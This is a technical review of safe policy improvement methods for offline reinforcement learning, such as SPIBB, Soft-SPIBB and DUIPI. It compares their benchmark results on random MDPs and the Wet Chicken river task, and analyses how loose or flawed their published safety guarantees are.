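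## Nine algorithms on random problems and the Wet Chicken river task

The 2019 comparisons left out two penalising methods, DUIPI and R-MIN. In 2022, Scholl and colleagues included both, along with their own two versions of Soft-SPIBB. They ran nine algorithms 10,000 times each on the random problems and on a second task, Wet Chicken, which they considered more realistic.

The nine algorithms are Basic RL, three penalising methods (RaMDP, R-MIN and DUIPI) and five restricting methods (Π_b-SPIBB, Π≤b-SPIBB, and the Approx, Adv-Approx and Lower-Approx versions of Soft-SPIBB). HCPI and Robust MDP are missing because of their poor results in 2019. Exact-Soft-SPIBB is missing because its linear programs often failed numerically. Scholl, who first reported the experiments in his 2021 thesis, found this with every solver he tried. Exact-Soft-SPIBB also took about ten times as long as the other algorithms.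 Each algorithm ran with parameters tuned for the task.

### The river

In Wet Chicken, which Scholl and colleagues took from a 2009 paper by Hans and Udluft, a boat moves on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a 5 × 5 grid of positions (x, y). The column x runs from 0 to 4, with the waterfall at x = 5, and the row y runs from 0 to 4 across the river. The reward rises with x, up to 4 in the last column. A boat that goes over the waterfall starts again at (0, 0). The task never ends, and with a discount factor of 0.95 all returns lie between 0 and 80.

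The person in the boat has five actions. Drifting does nothing, holding moves the boat back one column, and paddling back moves it back two. The other two actions move it one row to the left or right. In the same step, the river also moves the boat, so the new column is

round(x + a + v + τb)

where a is 0, −1 or −2 depending on the action, v = 0.6y is the stream, b = 3.5 − v is the strength of the turbulence, and τ is a random number between −1 and 1. If the result is 5 or more, the boat goes over. If it is negative, the boat ends up in column 0.

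The stream is strongest in row 4 and the turbulence in row 0. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Row y | Stream v | Turbulence b | Average column after paddling back from column 3 | Chance of going over when paddling back from column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 29% |
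| 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 45% |

Because v + b is always 3.5, the river can carry the boat forward by at most 3.5 columns. Paddling back from column 3 is therefore safe in every row, but turbulence can throw the boat back farther in some rows than in others. The boat stays closest to the waterfall in row 4, but if it reaches column 4 there, it goes over almost half the time. The optimal policy is a compromise that, according to Scholl, heads for (3, 3) and paddles back there.

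Scholl and colleagues wrote the baseline by hand, based on the general layout of the river. They guessed that the best position was in the middle, so their rule steers towards (2, 2) and paddles back once it is there. The baseline follows this rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five actions at random. Without the random actions, the data would contain only one action for each position.

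This baseline has a return of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random play and 43.1 for the optimal policy, so its quality η is 0.41, far below the 0.9 of the random problems. The guess about the position was wrong, and the action chosen there is also poor. Paddling back from (2, 2) leaves the boat in column 1.3 on average, while holding would leave it in column 2.2. Neither action can take the boat over the waterfall on that move, but holding puts it in column 4 about one time in five, and from there it can go over on the next move.

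### What the river tests that the random problems do not

On the random problems, the baseline's data contain hints about the optimal policy, and the second goal removes only some of them. Scholl points out that without that goal, an algorithm that took the most frequent action in each state might well find the optimal policy. Scholl also tried replacing the second goal with a trap that had a reward of −1, with extremely similar results. On Wet Chicken, taking the most frequent action would only recover the hand-made rule, which has a return of about 30.

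The baseline also rarely goes where the optimal policy would. From row 2, it enters row 3 only when it picks "right" at random, with a probability of 2% per move. Every other action that differs from the rule's choice has the same 2% probability. There are 100 such state-action pairs, four for each position, and together they make up 8% of the data. The dataset therefore needs 1,250 steps for their average count to reach 1.

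Because the turbulence is uneven, some rows need more observations than others for an equally accurate estimate of the average movement. The random part of a move has a standard deviation about three times as large in row 0 as in row 4, so row 0 needs about ten times as many observations. RaMDP, R-MIN and the SPIBB family measure uncertainty only by counts, so they treat the two rows alike. DUIPI should have an advantage here because it estimates the uncertainty of each value from the observed transitions.

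Mistakes probably also reduce returns more on the river than you would expect from its modest η. Scholl drew a million policies at random, each with one fixed action per position. Their returns ranged from about 3 to almost 42, but most were at the low end, and the hand-made rule beat a large share of them. On the random problems he checked, high and low returns were equally common.

### Results on both tasks

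Scholl and colleagues published the scores as curves. The table summarises their descriptions and those in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, the conference version of the paper. The entry for DUIPI's tail on Wet Chicken comes from Scholl's thesis. In the table, "Family" means the five restricting methods.

| Method | Random problems: mean | Random problems: 1%-CVaR | Wet Chicken: mean | Wet Chicken: 1%-CVaR |
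|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | behind RaMDP and DUIPI | worst overall | among the worst two | too low to appear on the plot |
| RaMDP | among the best two from 20 trajectories | very poor, especially with little data | best | below the family |
| DUIPI | among the best two from 20 trajectories | very poor below 100 trajectories, best above | among the worst two | competitive with the family |
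| R-MIN | poor with little data, then catches up | very poor, especially with little data | extremely poor with little data, then much better | below the family |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | best of the family, near Basic RL | best of the family | best of the family | best overall |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | slightly below Basic RL | close behind Lower-Approx | good | close behind Lower-Approx |
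| Π≤b-SPIBB and Π_b-SPIBB | lowest | last in the family, but good with little data | last in the family | last in the family |

On the random problems, the baseline had a labelled quality of η = 0.9. RaMDP and DUIPI had the highest mean performance from about 20 trajectories, or from 50 according to Scholl's thesis. When data were scarce, the family performed far better in the tail because its members stayed close to the baseline. DUIPI's 1%-CVaR was the highest only above 100 trajectories.

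The Wet Chicken datasets were single trajectories of different lengths. RaMDP again had the best mean, and the family again did better in the worst runs. Basic RL did much worse than on the random problems, even though this baseline leaves far more room for improvement. In the earlier tests by Laroche and colleagues, Basic RL was among the safest methods when the baseline was weak. But those weak baselines were nearly random and tried every action often, whereas the Wet Chicken baseline is mediocre and still repeats one action 92% of the time. How evenly the baseline tries its actions therefore seems to matter as much as how good it is.

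Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB had the best mean and tail performance in the SPIBB family on both tasks. It can drop a poorly sampled action without using any of its budget, which leaves more for raising the probability of promising ones. Π≤b-SPIBB can also drop such actions but cannot raise the probability of any action whose sample count is below the threshold, and Π_b-SPIBB can do neither. This matches their order on the random problems, where Π_b-SPIBB came last.

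Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB are too close to rank on Wet Chicken. Scholl and colleagues put Approx-Soft-SPIBB slightly ahead in the extended version of their paper, but list Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ahead for tail performance in the conference version. On the random problems, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB had slightly lower mean performance, so the additional condition that makes a safety proof possible reduced performance only slightly.

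Scholl also tested a one-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which the later papers left out. On the random problems it was the only algorithm whose 1%-CVaR never rose above the baseline, and on Wet Chicken its mean performance was among the worst.

### How firm the differences are

Scholl calculated standard errors for both measures, using resampling for the 1%-CVaR. For the random problems, on the normalised scale, the errors were below 0.001 for the mean and between 0.003 and 0.006 for the 1%-CVaR. The differences in the table are therefore not due to chance.

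On Wet Chicken, where scores are plain returns, the standard error of the mean was below 0.1. The standard error of the 1%-CVaR was between 0.2 and 0.7 for Basic RL, RaMDP, R-MIN and sometimes DUIPI, but almost always below 0.2 for the SPIBB family. The larger errors indicate that the worst runs of the penalising methods varied widely, and more than those of the SPIBB family, as one would expect if the baseline limits how badly a policy can perform.

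Scholl and colleagues conclude that penalising uncertain actions gives better mean performance and restricting the policy is safer. The evidence is weaker for the claim about mean performance. RaMDP is the only penalising method that led in mean performance on both tasks. R-MIN did badly on both with little data, and DUIPI's mean on Wet Chicken was among the worst. All five restricting methods showed the safety advantage with little data on both tasks, but they are closely related, so their results are not independent evidence.

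The choice between the two groups also depends on how often an operator will use the algorithm. An operator who tunes thousands of similar machines and can switch back after a bad result might prefer RaMDP's higher average. For an operator with a single turbine and no chance to test, the worst runs matter more, so Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB looks like the better choice on this evidence.

### Why caution can raise the average

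RaMDP and DUIPI performed better on average than Basic RL on the random problems, and most of the cautious methods did so on Wet Chicken. The methods' designers added caution to avoid bad outcomes, but Scholl and colleagues suggest that taking uncertainty into account also improves average performance.

This happens because Basic RL takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. Suppose the baseline's usual action is worth 0.5, and this value is known precisely from the data. Three rarely tried actions are each worth 0.4, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that at least one of these estimates exceeds 0.5 is 67%, so Basic RL earns 0.433 on average. A method that first subtracts one standard deviation from each uncertain estimate chooses a worse action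 only 19% of the time and earns 0.481 on average.

The cautious method does worse than Basic RL if the rare actions are better than the common one. If each rare action were worth 0.6, Basic RL would earn 0.597 and the cautious method 0.567. The cautious method therefore does better on average when rare actions are usually worse, which is likely if the baseline is good.

Too much caution again lowered average performance on the random problems. The two original SPIBB algorithms had the lowest means there because they ignore evidence about actions below the sample-count threshold, even when it is promising. On Wet Chicken, even these two did better than Basic RL, because Basic RL misestimated the values of many poorly sampled actions.

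### Why DUIPI may have failed on the river

DUIPI had one of the worst mean results on Wet Chicken, although it should benefit from uneven randomness. Scholl and colleagues attribute the poor result to problems estimating the variance in a more complex environment. A likely cause is how DUIPI adds up errors in the transition probabilities.

The probabilities of an action's possible next states must sum to 1, so if the estimate for one state is too high, the estimates for others must be too low. When the states have similar values, these errors largely cancel. DUIPI treats the errors as independent, so it multiplies each variance by the square of the next state's value and adds the results. Its uncertainty estimate therefore depends on how large the values are, when it should depend on how much they differ.

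Suppose an action has a count of 100 and leads to four equally likely positions. The table compares the correct standard error of the action's value with DUIPI's estimate, leaving out DUIPI's prior and any uncertainty about later steps.

| Values of the four next states | Correct standard error | DUIPI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 (typical of a random problem) | 0.011 | 0.049 |
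| 29, 30, 31, 32 (typical of Wet Chicken) | 0.11 | 2.6 |

DUIPI overestimates the error by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 24 in the second. With the penalty that Scholl and colleagues used on Wet Chicken (ξ = 0.5), DUIPI would prefer an action with a count of 20 over one with a count of 1,000 only if its estimated value were about 2.5 higher. That is a large margin, since the baseline and the optimum are only 13.3 apart. DUIPI would therefore mostly repeat the baseline's usual actions, which would explain both its low mean and a tail that Scholl found competitive with the SPIBB family's.

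Subtracting 1.5 from every reward on Wet Chicken could test this explanation. Because the task never ends, this would lower all values by 30 without changing which policy is best. If DUIPI's mean then rose sharply, that would show that the size of the values had lowered it.

### The repair of DUIPI

These results use a slightly modified version of the DUIPI algorithm that Schneegass and colleagues published in 2010. Scholl and colleagues found that the original sometimes chose actions that never appear in the data, so they barred such actions in any state that has an alternative.

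The original version could choose such actions because of its prior, the assumption in place before any data are used. Scholl's implementation starts every action with 0.1 imaginary transitions to each state. On a random problem with 50 states, an action with no real observations therefore has an estimated 2% probability of leading to each state, including both goals. Its estimated value is roughly that of an average state.

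An average state looks attractive to an agent far from the goal. If arriving in any state is worth about 0.5, the unseen action has an estimated value of 0.5 and a standard error of about 0.2. At ξ = 0.1, DUIPI subtracts only 0.02, which leaves 0.48, so it would choose this action over a well-known one worth 0.4.

A larger ξ would discourage such choices, but it would also penalise actions that appear in the data. On the random problems, Scholl's search gave ξ = 0.5 for the original version and 0.1 for the repaired one. His thesis shows a large improvement from the repair on these problems.

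R-MIN, SPIBB and, in the 2019 experiments, Basic RL already had some protection against unseen actions. The original DUIPI had none, so comparing it with these methods would mostly have shown the effect of the missing safeguard and little about whether estimating the variance helps.

The repair also makes DUIPI partly a restricting method, because it rules out some policies regardless of their estimated value. DUIPI's lead in the tail above 100 trajectories therefore comes from a mix of the two approaches, and an implementation of the 2010 description probably won't reproduce it.

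Scholl could not check his DUIPI program against the results of Schneegass and colleagues, because they had designed DUIPI for learning while acting. Instead, he checked that a larger ξ made the policy favour well-sampled actions, and he debugged each step. A programming error could therefore also explain DUIPI's low mean on the river task.

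## How the proven guarantees compare with what happened in the runs

Three of the algorithms that Scholl and colleagues tested in 2022, Π_b-SPIBB, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and DUIPI, come with a bound on how far the new policy can fall below the baseline. The first two bounds are formulas that can be calculated for a given benchmark. At the settings that performed best, both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

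### The Π_b-SPIBB theorem on the gridworld

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy from Π_b-SPIBB loses at most

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( (2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

Here V_max is the largest absolute value an expected return can take, and M̂ is the estimated model. The final bracketed term is the improvement that M̂ predicts.

The proof treats the poorly sampled actions as part of the environment. Every policy that Π_b-SPIBB can choose takes those actions exactly as often as the baseline does, so data collected by the baseline already show their effect. These policies differ only in how they choose among actions with a count of at least N∧. With probability 1−δ, the estimated transition probabilities for those actions differ from the true ones by at most e, the square root in the formula. An error of e at every step changes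 a policy's return by at most 2eV_max/(1−γ). The estimated return might be too high by that amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline, which gives the factor of 4.

The gridworld has 25 states and four actions, V_max is 1 and γ is 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 10, the logarithm is 25.6, the square root is 2.26 and the factor in front is 80, so the first term of ζ is about 181. The predicted improvement can reduce this by at most 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the loss is at most about 180, while the largest possible loss on this task is 0.4, the baseline's return.

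The guarantee is also uninformative at the other thresholds that Laroche and colleagues tried. The first term is 256 at N∧ = 5 and 57 at N∧ = 100. Reducing ζ to 1 would take a threshold of about 328,000, and the guarantee would still permit every possible policy. It rules out policies only when ζ is below 0.4, which takes about 2 million observations per action, or 0.9 million if the estimated model predicts an improvement of 0.2. In the largest dataset, which had 10,000 trajectories, an action that the baseline takes once per trajectory was observed about 10,000 times.

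SPIBB's safety on the gridworld is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not explain. Laroche and colleagues note that an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues gives a trivial bound in all the SPIBB experiments, because its error term reaches 2, the largest possible difference between two probability distributions. With the SPIBB theorem, the user can avoid this by raising N∧, but at N∧ = 10 the error term is still 2.26, so the same objection applies to the thresholds Laroche and colleagues used.

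The formula gives such large numbers because it has to cover the worst MDP of a given size. It includes V_max because the proof allows a misjudged transition to reduce the return by as much as the whole task is worth. On the grid, a slip takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, whose value usually differs by a few hundredths. The term 2^|S| covers every possible set of next states, although a move on the grid can end in at most four cells. The proof also allows the errors at all steps to push the return in the same direction. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that one factor of 2 is unnecessary. Removing it would only lower 181 to 91. Setting δ = 1, which gives up all confidence, would lower 181 to 170.

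On the random problems with 50 states, the first term of the bound is about 236 at N∧ = 10. Laroche and colleagues observed a loss of roughly 0.025 in return there with a very good baseline, and they write that the theory predicts this loss. The theorem does allow it, but it would also allow a policy that never reached the goal.

Robust MDP had no useful guarantee either. With its safety test on, it returned the baseline policy on every gridworld dataset with fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

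### The flaw in Soft-SPIBB's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems for Soft-SPIBB. One of them applies to the one-step versions of the algorithm. For the full versions, the authors needed the other theorem, which rests on an extra assumption. There must be a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state s and action a,

Σ_{s′,a′} e(s′,a′) π_b(a′|s′) P(s′|s,a) ≤ κ e(s,a)

where P is the true transition probability and e is the error function, a constant divided by √N. The left side is the average error of the next state-action pair when the baseline chooses the next action. The assumption says that this average is at most κ times the error of the current pair.

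The proof needs this assumption because the error in an action's value combines the error in its own reward and transitions with γ times the error in the values that follow. Under the assumption, the expected error t steps later is at most κ^t times the current one, and discounting multiplies it by γ^t. The sum of these bounds is finite only if κγ is below 1, in which case it equals e(s,a)/(1 − κγ).

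Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption fails on a very simple MDP. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to each of n end states with probability 1/n. If the data contain N visits to the starting state, the end states also receive N visits in total. If these are split evenly, each end state has N/n visits and an error √n times as large as the starting state's. An uneven split makes the average error even larger, so the assumption fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ.

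Two end states are enough to violate the assumption for any γ above 0.707. Suppose the starting state has 100 visits and each of the two end states has 50. With e = 1/√N, the error is 0.10 in the starting state and 0.14 in each end state, a ratio of 1.41. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a ratio of at most 1.05.

The assumption fails on a purpose-built example but might still hold on ordinary problems, so Scholl and colleagues also checked it on the random problems. For discount factors above 0.6, which include the benchmark's 0.95, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which it held for every state-action pair.

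The reason is probably that the most frequent state-action pair in a dataset almost always violates it. Unless that pair ends the episode, the pairs that follow have the same count or a lower one, so their errors are at least as large. To keep their average error within 5% of the first pair's, they would need counts of around 90% of its count. That is very unlikely when an action can lead to four different states and the baseline chooses among four actions in each.

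The counterexample refutes the assumption, but it does not show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. Its MDP has only one action, so every policy is identical to the baseline and none can perform worse. Soft-SPIBB's good experimental results also stand, but the full algorithm lacks a safety proof. Before Scholl and colleagues reported the flaw, others had repeated the claim that it had one, including Simão and colleagues, who described the bound as looser than SPIBB's.

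It was in fact so loose that it would have said nothing about the benchmark even if the assumption had held. One term of the permitted loss is

(1+γ) ε V_max / ((1−γ)² (1−κγ))

With γ = 0.95, κ = 1, V_max = 1 and the budget of ε = 2 from the main plots, this is 31,200.

### The corrected theorem and its price

Scholl and colleagues repaired the theorem behind the one-step versions, and built Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB to satisfy its conditions. The new policy has to stay within the budget ε, and in every state its actions must have at least as high an average observed return as the baseline's. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's value in every state is at most

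εG_max/(1−γ)

below the baseline's, where G_max is the largest absolute value of a single observed return.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between the two policies. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. The difference in return is

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q_b(s,a) [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)]

where Q_b(s,a) is the true value of taking action a and then following the baseline. Scholl and colleagues split Q_b into its estimate from the data and the error of that estimate. The part with the estimate can't be negative, because the extra condition requires exactly that. The part with the error is at most εG_max in each state, because the budget limits the policy change weighted by the error. The visits d(s) sum to 1/(1−γ), which gives the bound.

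The size of the dataset does not appear in this bound, so an operator who chooses ε knows the guaranteed level before seeing any data. With less data, the error function is larger, so the same ε allows a smaller change to the policy.

Besides ruling out some improvements through its extra condition, the correction uses less data to estimate the baseline's values and can loosen the bound. Nadjahi and colleagues took these values from the estimated model and bounded their error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations. But a value from the estimated model also depends on data from all the later states, including trajectories that never passed through the state-action pair in question, and Scholl and colleagues did not see how the inequality could apply to it. They instead use the average return observed after each visit to the pair, which ignores those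 other trajectories. Single returns can lie further from zero than any expected return, so their bound contains G_max instead of V_max.

The theorem also requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. On Wet Chicken, the dataset is one long trajectory, so these returns can overlap. If the boat returns to the same position after five steps and takes the same action, the earlier return consists of five rewards plus 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 times the later return. Keeping only visits at least 100 steps apart would make the overlap negligible but would discard data. Without such a selection, the theorem does not strictly cover the Wet Chicken runs.

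### Choosing the settings for the guarantee

In the tuned comparisons, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ran with δ = 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at this setting because it holds with probability at least 1 − δ = 0. The budget on Wet Chicken was ε = 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward centres the returns on zero without changing which policy is best. This reduces G_max from 80 to 40, so the permitted loss is 1 × 40/0.05 = 800.

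Scholl and colleagues then repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings that give a meaningful bound, which should hold in at least 99% of runs. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB they set ε = 0.01, which allows a return up to 8 below the baseline's. They also raised the baseline's share of random actions from 10% to 20%, which lowered its return from 29.8 to 29.5. The guaranteed return is therefore 21.5, only slightly above the 20.7 earned by choosing every action at random.

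The runs used two error functions. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality and depends only on the number of observations. The second comes from a 2009 inequality by Maurer and Pontil and also uses the variance of the observed returns. If the returns after an action hardly vary, a few observations are enough to estimate their average well, but the first function gives the same error as it would for returns that vary widely.

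The next table shows the difference for an action whose returns are assumed to have a standard deviation of 8, a tenth of their possible range. Each margin is the largest error in the average return that the inequality allows for, with 99% confidence that the margins hold for all 125 state-action pairs at once. After a million steps, the baseline has taken its usual action in an average position about 33,600 times, and each of the other actions about 1,600 times.

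| Count | Standard error of the average | Hoeffding margin | Maurer–Pontil margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 18 | 24 |
| 1,600 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 33,600 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

At a count of 1,600, Hoeffding's margin is more than 20 standard errors. The Maurer–Pontil margin is half as wide at that count, but it is wider than Hoeffding's at a count of 100 because the Maurer–Pontil inequality has an extra term roughly inversely proportional to the count. The inequality also requires a value for G_max, which is known for Wet Chicken but might not be elsewhere.

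These margins determine how much the policy can change. After a million steps with ε = 0.01, the algorithm can move at most 7 percentage points of probability from the usual action to another in an average position, or 16 points with the Maurer–Pontil margins. The baseline takes its usual action 84% of the time, so the new policy must still take that action most of the time.

For 99% confidence, DUIPI's guarantee requires a penalty parameter ξ of at least 2.33. The guaranteed performance level depends on the variance of the policy DUIPI produces, so it can't be known in advance.

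DUIPI's guarantee is also only an estimate, because the algorithm uses a first-order (linear) formula to carry errors from one step to the next, leaves out correlations between the errors of different state-action pairs, and treats the values as normally distributed. The bound for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is a theorem, provided the returns are independent.

### Results of the bound test

The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs at each dataset size. The baseline's return is 29.5, and the optimal return is 43.1.

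| Steps in the dataset | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | Guaranteed level for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
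| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, a million steps brought the worst runs only a fifth of the way from the baseline to the optimum. The Maurer–Pontil version more than doubled that gain with the same guaranteed level. In the tuned comparison, which did not rely on the guarantee, Scholl and colleagues found no significant benefit from the Maurer–Pontil error function. A tighter inequality matters much more when the error function has to bound the estimation error than when the user can rescale it by changing ε.

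Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI only removed the baseline's random actions and otherwise followed the hand-written rule, so its return stayed at 29.7. By 500,000 steps it performed far better than both versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. DUIPI's guaranteed return reached the baseline's return at 100,000 steps. From then on, if its approximations hold, DUIPI was guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, whereas the guaranteed return of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB at ε = 0.01 stays at 21.5 however much data there is.

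Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB improves less under a stricter guarantee. Halving ε to 0.005 raises the guaranteed level to 25.5 but lowers the 1%-CVaR after a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and from 35.4 to 33.2 with Maurer and Pontil's. Raising the confidence to 99.9% has a smaller effect, lowering the 1%-CVaR to 31.9 and 34.9 respectively, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases Hoeffding's margin by only 11%, while halving ε halves the permitted change.

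For DUIPI, 99.9% confidence did not change the 1%-CVaR after a million steps. At 500,000 steps it lowered the 1%-CVaR from 37.7 to 35.4, and on smaller datasets DUIPI only removed the random actions.

### No violations in 10,000 runs

No run fell below its guaranteed level. With no violations in 10,000 runs, the true violation rate for a given algorithm and dataset size is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%.

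The settings permitted violations in up to 1% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 violations, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 10⁴³. The real rate is therefore at least 30 times lower than the permitted one. The bounds are loose on this task, so the algorithms could have changed the policy more and achieved higher returns while still meeting the guarantee. Scholl and colleagues also read the absence of violations as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

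The 1%-CVaR, the average return over the worst 1% of runs, supports the same conclusion. If a guaranteed level held in exactly 99% of runs, the worst 1% would all fall below it, and so would their average. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, that average was at least 8.1 above the guaranteed level at every dataset size. It was also above the baseline's return, so fewer than 1% of runs did worse than the baseline, although the theorem would have allowed returns close to those of random play.

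After a million steps, DUIPI's bound was much closer, with a gap of 0.4. Its approximations could have made the bound too optimistic, but on this task they did not. One likely reason is that DUIPI overestimates its uncertainty on the river, where all values are large. The overestimate would be smaller on a task with values near zero, so the bound might be too optimistic there.

Results from one river environment can't show that the theorem for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB gives a loose bound everywhere, because the bound has to hold for every MDP with the same number of states and actions and the same range of returns, including some where errors do far more damage.

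The tuned comparisons also provide no further evidence about violations, even though some of their runs fell below the baseline. On Wet Chicken, the permitted loss of 800 put the guaranteed level at about −770. No policy there can have a return below 0, so no run could have violated the bound.

### The threshold that Π_b-SPIBB would need

Scholl and colleagues left Π_b-SPIBB out of the bound test because its guarantee requires too many observations. Without the predicted improvement, solving the theorem's formula for the threshold gives

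N∧ = 32 V_max² log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / (ζ²(1−γ)²)

Wet Chicken has 25 states and five actions, and Scholl and colleagues give V_max as about 20 after centring the returns. They report a threshold of 1,832,114 for the same permitted loss of 8 and δ = 0.05.

These inputs actually give about 2.07 million. The printed figure is the result for δ = 0.95, so the confidence level was probably entered where the formula needs the probability of error. The printed formula also lacks the square on V_max, although the printed figure was calculated with it.

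The mistake does not affect their decision, because the correct threshold is even higher. In the bound test, the baseline takes a given unusual action in an average position about once every 625 total steps. That action would reach a count of 2.07 million only after about 1.3 billion steps, and the largest dataset had one million.

The tuned experiment on the same river used N∧ = 7, and at that threshold the theorem permits a loss of about 4,350. Later researchers have replaced this bound with a tighter one based on the inverse incomplete beta function. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the newer bound as the best known.

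## Experiments that cut the data needed: tighter thresholds, shared parameters and shields

In *More for Less* (2023), Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues derived the tighter bound for SPIBB, which allows lower thresholds, and measured how much less data the algorithm needs with them. Two later papers instead give SPIBB extra knowledge about the task, namely which transition probabilities are equal (2025) and which states are dangerous (2026).

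### Splitting a move into two-way steps

The original bound on SPIBB's loss contains the term 2^|S| because it allows for every possible set of next states. Wienhöft and colleagues rewrite the MDP so that no action has more than two possible next states, which leaves only 2² = 4 sets.

A move in the gridworld can end in four cells, with probabilities of 75%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The rewriting turns it into three steps:

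1. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 75%. Otherwise it enters an artificial waiting state.
2. From there it slips to the left with probability 0.10/0.25 = 40%. Otherwise it enters another waiting state.
3. From there it slips to the right with probability 0.10/0.15 = 67%, and otherwise goes backwards.

The probability of going backwards is still 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.33 = 5%. The waiting states give no reward and add no discounting, so each policy's return is unchanged. The recorded transitions are split in the same way. Only the proof needs the rewritten MDP and data, so an operator can run SPIBB as usual with a lower threshold.

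The rewritten MDP has more states, up to |S|²|A|, but the logarithmic term in the bound changes from log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) to log(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The original threshold therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new one grows only with the logarithm of that number. With four actions, the new threshold is lower for any task with at least seven states.

Having only two outcomes also allows a more exact calculation, because a single unknown probability p then describes each action. If one outcome has occurred k₁ times and the other k₂ times, and every value of p was equally likely beforehand, p follows a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. This second version uses the inverse incomplete beta function to find an interval that contains p with the required probability. The interval is narrower than the margin from the general inequality.

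The table gives the count that each bound requires for a permitted loss of 0.1 with 90% confidence. It uses the settings of Wienhöft and colleagues (four actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95) and leaves out the predicted improvement.

| States | Original bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 12.5 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 20.9 million | 15.9 million |
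| 376 | 347 million | 24.3 million | 19.2 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues say the first two bounds differ by a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of just under 5 there and reach 10 at about 250 states. The researchers also note that collecting more than 10 million observations of every state-action pair is still infeasible in practice.

Part of the proof looks incomplete. Suppose a gridworld move has a count of 100, with outcomes in the proportions above. The first of its three steps has 100 observations, the second has 25 and the third has 15. The proof sets no minimum count for the later steps because it includes them among the poorly sampled actions that the new policy copies from the baseline. But in the original SPIBB proof, such actions merge with the action before them, and the merged move would have four outcomes again. The bound may still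 hold, but the published proof does not show why the later steps add no error.

### The same guarantee with a lower threshold

Wienhöft and colleagues tested the new thresholds on the gridworld, Wet Chicken and Resource Gathering, a task with 376 states in which the agent collects gold and gems on a grid while avoiding enemies. They reused the 2019 baseline for the gridworld and trained one with Q-learning for Wet Chicken. For Resource Gathering, they used the optimal policy, modified to take each non-optimal action with probability 0.00001.

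The experiments compared thresholds that give the same guarantee. For each task, the researchers picked three thresholds for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss the original theorem permits at each, and found the thresholds that permit the same loss under the new bounds. They then ran SPIBB with all these thresholds, 1,000 times for each dataset size, and reported the mean, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR.

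Under the formulas with δ = 0.1, a threshold of 100 on the gridworld corresponds to 55 with the two-successor bound and 27 with the beta bound. On Resource Gathering, a threshold of 1,000 corresponds to 71 and 37, respectively.

Both new versions approached the optimum with less data than standard SPIBB. On the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. Across the three tasks, the reduction in data needed roughly matched the reduction in the threshold, as expected, because counts grow in proportion to the dataset. Basic RL was again unreliable, with CVaR well below the baseline at several dataset sizes on every task. Wienhöft and colleagues do not report how often each version of SPIBB fell below the baseline.

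The guarantee held fixed in the experiment is empty, because the original theorem permits every possible policy at such low thresholds. The experiment therefore compares SPIBB with itself at three thresholds, and an operator could have chosen the lowest by tuning, without a new theorem.

### Pooling observations from different states

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) covers tasks where the same unknown probability applies in many places. For example, a robot might drive forward in two rooms with the same kind of floor. The operator does not know the probability p that the wheels grip, but knows it is the same in both rooms.

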